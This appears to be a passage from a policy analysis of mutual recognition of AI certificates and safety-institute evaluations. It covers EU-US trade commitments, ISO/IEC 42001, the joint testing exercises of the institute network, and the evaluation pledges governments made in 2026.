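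### Trade talks in 2025 and 2026

The Leuven meeting appears to have been the TTC's last at ministerial level. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, tariffs dominated the trade relationship. Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a deal in July, and the Commission published its terms on 21 August in the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025).

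The statement still covered conformity assessment, and in some areas its plans were more ambitious than the TTC's. The two sides said they intended to recognise each other's car standards, which would be a form of equivalence. They also promised to "facilitate conformity assessments to cover additional industrial sectors", without naming any. The EU confirmed that American bodies can certify radio equipment against all the essential requirements of European law, including those on cybersecurity. The statement proposed no agreement on AI certification and mentioned AI only in connection with a European plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

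The two sides also committed to negotiating an MRA on cybersecurity, which could affect AI indirectly. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. If the new MRA allowed American bodies to carry out assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act, their work could help an American developer comply with part of the AI Act. The developer would still have to show that its system met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

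In 2026 the tariff provisions moved ahead first, and EU member states gave their final approval to the tariff deal on 25 June (The Straits Times, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope supported the deal and described the framework as a foundation for addressing barriers to trade, investment and innovation (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber, BusinessEurope Welcome U.S.-EU Trade Pact*, 2026). By August the United States was pressing the EU over its non-tariff commitments. CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) describes an American demand that month for looser European laws on the environmental and social impact of companies' supply chains.

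### What the United States could offer in return

MRAs normally benefit exporters on both sides, but the United States has no federal certification scheme for AI. Its standards agency, NIST, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the TTC roadmap describes as "not a compliance mechanism". European laboratories would therefore have no general American AI certificate to issue. At first, an agreement would mainly help American developers selling to Europe. The telecommunications annex of the 1998 agreement, by contrast, came to mainly help European exporters selling to the United States.

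Medical devices are the clearest candidate for real mutual recognition. The FDA reviews many AI-based devices before sale, and it could agree to rely on some European assessments of them. But this would revive the part of the 1998 agreement where the FDA was least willing to rely on others, and AI would make the regulators' task harder.

The United States could instead offer something outside AI, such as lower tariffs. The 2025 joint statement already included tariffs and conformity assessment in the same deal. Lower tariffs might satisfy European exporters, but European regulators would still not know whether an American assessor was competent. To assure them, the United States would need an authority to choose and supervise the assessors. NIST already designates American laboratories under the telecommunications annex, so the lack of a domestic AI certificate would not by itself prevent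 NIST from taking on this role.

### The OECD's work on compatible rules

The OECD, whose members include the United States and most EU countries, has concentrated on making AI policies compatible. Its most authoritative text on the subject is the Recommendation on AI, a legally non-binding document that member governments adopted in 2019. When they revised it in 2024, they added a call for countries to cooperate on interoperable AI governance and policy. The Recommendation also supports global technical standards, which could make national assessments easier to compare, but it does not oblige any country to accept another's certificates.

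The OECD paper *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) compared several frameworks, including NIST's and the proposed EU AI Act, and found that they followed broadly similar steps. Developers might therefore be able to use one internal process in several markets. The similarity is less helpful for mutual recognition, because two regulators can both require a risk assessment and still disagree about which risks are acceptable.

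Since 2025 the OECD has also run a reporting system for companies that follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Each company answers a common set of questions about its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Several governments can use the same report, which may save some paperwork. But companies write the reports about themselves, so a regulator could not treat them as independent assessments.

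The OECD's AI website also publishes guest posts by outside authors. A proposal for mutual recognition in one of these posts is its author's opinion, not a position of the OECD or its members. The same caution applies to OECD working papers, including the 2016 study by Correia de Brito and colleagues.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

One kind of AI certificate is already accepted across borders without a treaty. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation manages its development or use of AI. A company can hire an accredited certification body to audit its system.

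The accreditation gives the certificate its value abroad, because accreditors in the arrangement now run by Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) trust one another's work. A hospital in Japan could therefore have some confidence in a certificate from an accredited Korean certifier it had never heard of. This recognition is limited by scope, however, and an accreditor may have it for management-system certification in general but not for every standard in that field. A careful buyer would check whether the accreditor's recognition covers ISO/IEC 42001.

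Even a fully recognised certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act, because it covers the organisation and not a particular system. A company might document its risks carefully, assign clear responsibilities and review its work every year, yet still sell X-ray software that misses too many tumours. Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body must examine both the developer's quality management and the AI system's technical documentation.

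ISO/IEC 42001 certification also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the standard is not a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. European standards organisations have been writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management that the Act requires. One reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage risks in light of its own objectives, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not make a certifier a notified body.

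An ISO/IEC 42001 audit may still save a developer some work. Records of risk reviews, staff training and past incidents can be useful evidence under the AI Act, and a developer that already keeps them will probably need less preparation for a notified body's visit.

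## Recognising safety-institute evaluations, 2023 to 2026

General-purpose models receive no certificates, so proposals to recognise foreign assessments of frontier models concern safety institutes' evaluations. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. Governments launched a network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members want to examine many of the same models, most of them American. So far, each institute decides for itself how much weight to give another's results.

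### The proposals

The Future Society, a think tank, made an early case for recognition in a guest post on the OECD's AI website. *Safer together* (2024) argued that under mutual recognition, a model tested by one institute could "gain credibility across the entire network". Institutes would avoid repeating each other's work, and developers would face less cost and bureaucracy. A single arrangement would also replace the 45 bilateral agreements that the ten founding members would otherwise need.

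The savings would differ from those of an ordinary MRA. A developer selling X-ray software pays for its own assessments, whereas safety institutes mostly test at public expense. Recognition would instead spare developers staff time, delay before release and the security risk of giving another team an unreleased model. "Credibility" is also a loose term, since the post does not specify whether a second institute would have to accept the first one's finding or could repeat a test it doubted.

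The same post warns that if institutes specialise and leave critical safety work to partners, a change of government or a diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation, with serious consequences. An institute that had stopped testing for biological risks because a partner did it well would no longer have the specialists it needed to start again.

A more detailed scheme came from Oxford in March 2025. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sorted possible joint work between the EU's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute into four levels: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. They placed mutual recognition of evaluation results under collaboration, the closest level. But they would keep tests separate if the tests require highly sensitive information or deep access to a model, and would let each side adapt its risk thresholds to its own priorities.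 They also saw some value in duplication, because two institutes can learn something by interpreting the same results independently when methods are uncertain.

These exceptions exclude much of what a government would most like to know. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are among the most sensitive, and an institute may be unable to show a foreign partner the questions it asked. When the brief appeared, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations, so at first there would have been only UK evaluations to recognise. Their legal powers also differ, since the AI Office is a regulator that can investigate breaches of the AI Act and the UK institute has no such power.

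*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a much more ambitious scheme, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or models. It would check whether a country's oversight of AI met international minimum standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee aviation safety. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

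Jurisdictional certification is closer to equivalence than to an ordinary MRA, because countries would be trusting each other's regulators. It is meant to discourage a race to the bottom, since a government that relaxed its oversight below the minimum would lose access to markets. But the penalty works only if participating countries are willing to impose it on a large economy. Banning goods from the United States or China would hurt the countries imposing the ban, and customs officers would struggle to tell which goods AI had helped to make. Trager and colleagues made the plan conditional on governments first agreeing on the risks and on minimum standards.

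Recognition could also extend to private evaluators. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* argues that independent evaluation is far more valuable when the systems providing it are interoperable across countries. Fathom is an advocacy group that campaigns for such evaluators in the United States, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Private evaluators would bring back the problem of developers choosing a lenient assessor, which government institutes largely avoid.

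### Why an evaluation is harder to recognise than a certificate

A certificate for X-ray software confirms that a particular version meets requirements set by law, whereas a frontier AI evaluation usually has no agreed pass mark. When the British government introduced its safety institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not designate any AI system as safe. A foreign government therefore cannot recognise the institute's evaluations as findings that a system is safe.

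Suppose the UK institute reports that a model completed 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks (the figures here are invented). Canada might accept the figure as a correct measurement but disagree about how much the model would help a real attacker. Even if the two countries agreed on that too, Canada might want extra safeguards at scores of 30 per cent or more, and Britain only at 50 or more. An agreement to recognise results would therefore have to specify whether it covers the measurement, its interpretation or the decision that follows. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly list the conduct of evaluations, their interpretation and risk thresholds as separate activities.

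Developers can also change a model after it is tested by retraining it, revising its instructions or filters, or connecting it to new tools. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Voluntary testing by an institute has no comparable rule, so a finding about a version tested in March may not describe the one that customers use in June. Safeguards matter especially because a model may be able to explain a dangerous procedure but refuse to do so, and its ability and its refusal require different tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment organised by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international body, recommends that evaluators distinguish harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

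Reassuring results are the hardest for another government to rely on. If testers find that a model can carry out a cyberattack, the other government can ask to see a demonstration. If they find no such ability, the model may lack it, or the testers may have used poor prompts, too few attempts or the wrong tools. The other government then has to judge how thorough the testing was.

### What happened when institutes tested together

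In December 2024 the American and British institutes published joint results from their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model. Each institute ran its own hacking tests. The American institute used 40 public challenges, and o1 solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Of the challenges at the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the best comparison model.

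A government that relied on the American figures would have concluded that o1 was better at hacking than its rivals, while one that relied on the British figures would have concluded the opposite. The two teams used different challenges, so their results could differ without either having made a mistake. Chance probably also accounts for part of both gaps, because there were so few challenges. The American lead was 18 tasks to 14.

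In the network's joint exercises, the institutes tried to find out where such differences come from. They treated the exercises as a way to improve methods rather than as verdicts on the models.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, answers that depart from a supplied text, multilingual ability | Several |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards | Ten, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu |
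| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models acting as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks | Several |

In the first exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, testers found that seemingly small choices about how to run a test could change a model's score. The second, led by Singapore, used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The scoring was also inconsistent, because the AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. The institutes concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture, better-tested instructions for the AI grader and clearer guidelines for human reviewers. A finding that a model is safe in English would therefore be a poor basis for a decision in Kenya, even if a competent institute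 produced it.

The third exercise concerned agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. Agents give testers many more choices, such as which tools to provide, how long to let the agent work and how often it may try again. The effect of repeated attempts alone can be large. If a model has a probability *p* of completing a task on one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

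1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is 10 per cent, an institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10 per cent, while one that allows ten will report about 65 per cent. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying. An institute reading a partner's report therefore needs the settings, the tasks and preferably the records of what the model did, as well as the score.

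The exercises had limits. In the first two, the institutes tested models whose weights anyone can download, so every team could work on the same copy without asking a developer's permission. Before release, governments usually worry about the most capable closed models, and to test those an institute often has to rely on whatever access the developer offers. The public benchmarks used for agents are also easier to share than the private tests institutes depend on for the most dangerous capabilities.

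Agreement on methods has improved since then. In February 2026 the network published areas of consensus on automated evaluations, in which software runs the tests and scores the answers. This should make some results easier to compare. However, the World Internet Conference group still warned in November that different benchmarks and risk classifications could lead to different conclusions about the same model. It recommended starting with exchanges on methods and joint evaluations.

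### Access depends on developers and their governments

The UK institute needs access to unreleased models to evaluate them, and leading developers have voluntarily given it that access. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting recounted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

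The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. US review came first "because they're American companies", the official said, describing this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, making it available only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones.

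On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. According to a Reuters account of that report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies had yet responded to requests for comment.

The American concern was understandable, since a government may want time to repair its own computer systems before more people gain access to a model that can find weaknesses in them. But the episode closely fits the warning about overreliance in *Safer together*. If Britain had run down its own testing and relied on American results, it would have had no independent check. Even with its own testers, it would have had to trust the American finding or wait for the public release if it had lost access to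 the models. Testing after release comes too late to influence the developer's decision and usually gives outsiders less access to the model.

Britain's position was weaker than that of an importing country under the 1998 trade agreement. An importing country's regulator can challenge a foreign laboratory, examine goods on its own market and order a recall. The UK institute has no legal power to demand an unreleased model from an American company, and the voluntary arrangement gave it no joint committee to complain to. Recognition can reduce duplicate testing when both institutes could do the work, but when only one has access to the model, the other comes closer to depending on it.

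### The commitments of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments made several new promises about evaluation. The wording sometimes resembles that of mutual recognition agreements, but the promises require much less of governments.

On 21 September, at the time of the UN General Assembly, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It urges companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. It also urges governments to coordinate common standards and ensure that countries in every region can obtain "trusted evaluation". The signatories asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. By the next day,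 21 countries had signed, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

Giving every country access to trusted evaluation might in practice mean that smaller countries rely on the findings of larger ones. The signatories did not say whose evaluations they would trust, or what would happen if two evaluators disagreed. Their proposed institution could one day answer these questions, but they committed only to the idea of exploring it.

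Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. They promise in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Of the three texts, this one's wording is the closest to that of an MRA, but it refers to recognition of security practices, not of one institute's findings about a model. The two governments will hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods, but will only explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

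The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. Nine countries signed it, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The US government did not sign it. Under the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared standards, tools and methods. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results.

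Publication in a common format would be real progress, because a second institute could see more easily why its own results differed. But the exception for sensitive findings will probably keep many of the most important ones from being published. The commitment on access is even looser, since developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company could sign that and still let the US government test first. The declaration also refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each authority can choose which standards it recognises.

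| Commitment | Shared methods | Comparable results | Coordinated tests | Duty to accept another state's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Urges common standards | No commitment on test results | None | None |
| UK–Canada partnership | Exchanges on methods and work on standards | No common format | To be explored | None |
| Paris Declaration | Common framework and tools | Standardised publication of non-sensitive findings | Technical cooperation, with no specified joint tests | None |

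A government could keep every promise in the table and still disregard all of its partners' findings. A duty to accept those findings would need provisions that none of these texts contains. The parties would have to name the institutes whose results count, define which tests are covered, settle what a government must do when it receives a result, and create a way to challenge doubtful findings.

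### How countries score on mutual recognition

The World Internet Conference assessment rated 24 countries on 22 indicators of how ready they are to govern frontier AI. It used public information up to 31 August 2026, so it predates all three autumn commitments. It placed countries in five tiers on each indicator and treated the top two as evidence of "relatively stable arrangements". Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (seven at most) reached those tiers on the indicator that includes mutual recognition.

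That indicator combines mutual recognition of certification with dispute resolution and the capacity to enforce rules across borders. A country might score well because its authorities cooperate on enforcement, or poorly despite accepting some foreign certificates, so the scores do not show how many countries practise mutual recognition. The indicator also concerns recognition of certification, not of safety institutes' findings.

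A separate indicator covers participation in international bodies, the interoperability of standards and the sharing of evaluation protocols. More than half of the countries, at least 13, had relatively stable arrangements in these areas. The share was again below 30 per cent for sharing risk information and holding joint exercises across borders. The researchers caution against reading the assessment as a ranking, and the broad indicators make small differences hard to interpret. But the gap between joining international work and having routine arrangements to act on it is consistent with the autumn texts, in which governments promised to compare methods and results but kept the right to decide for themselves which findings to accept.
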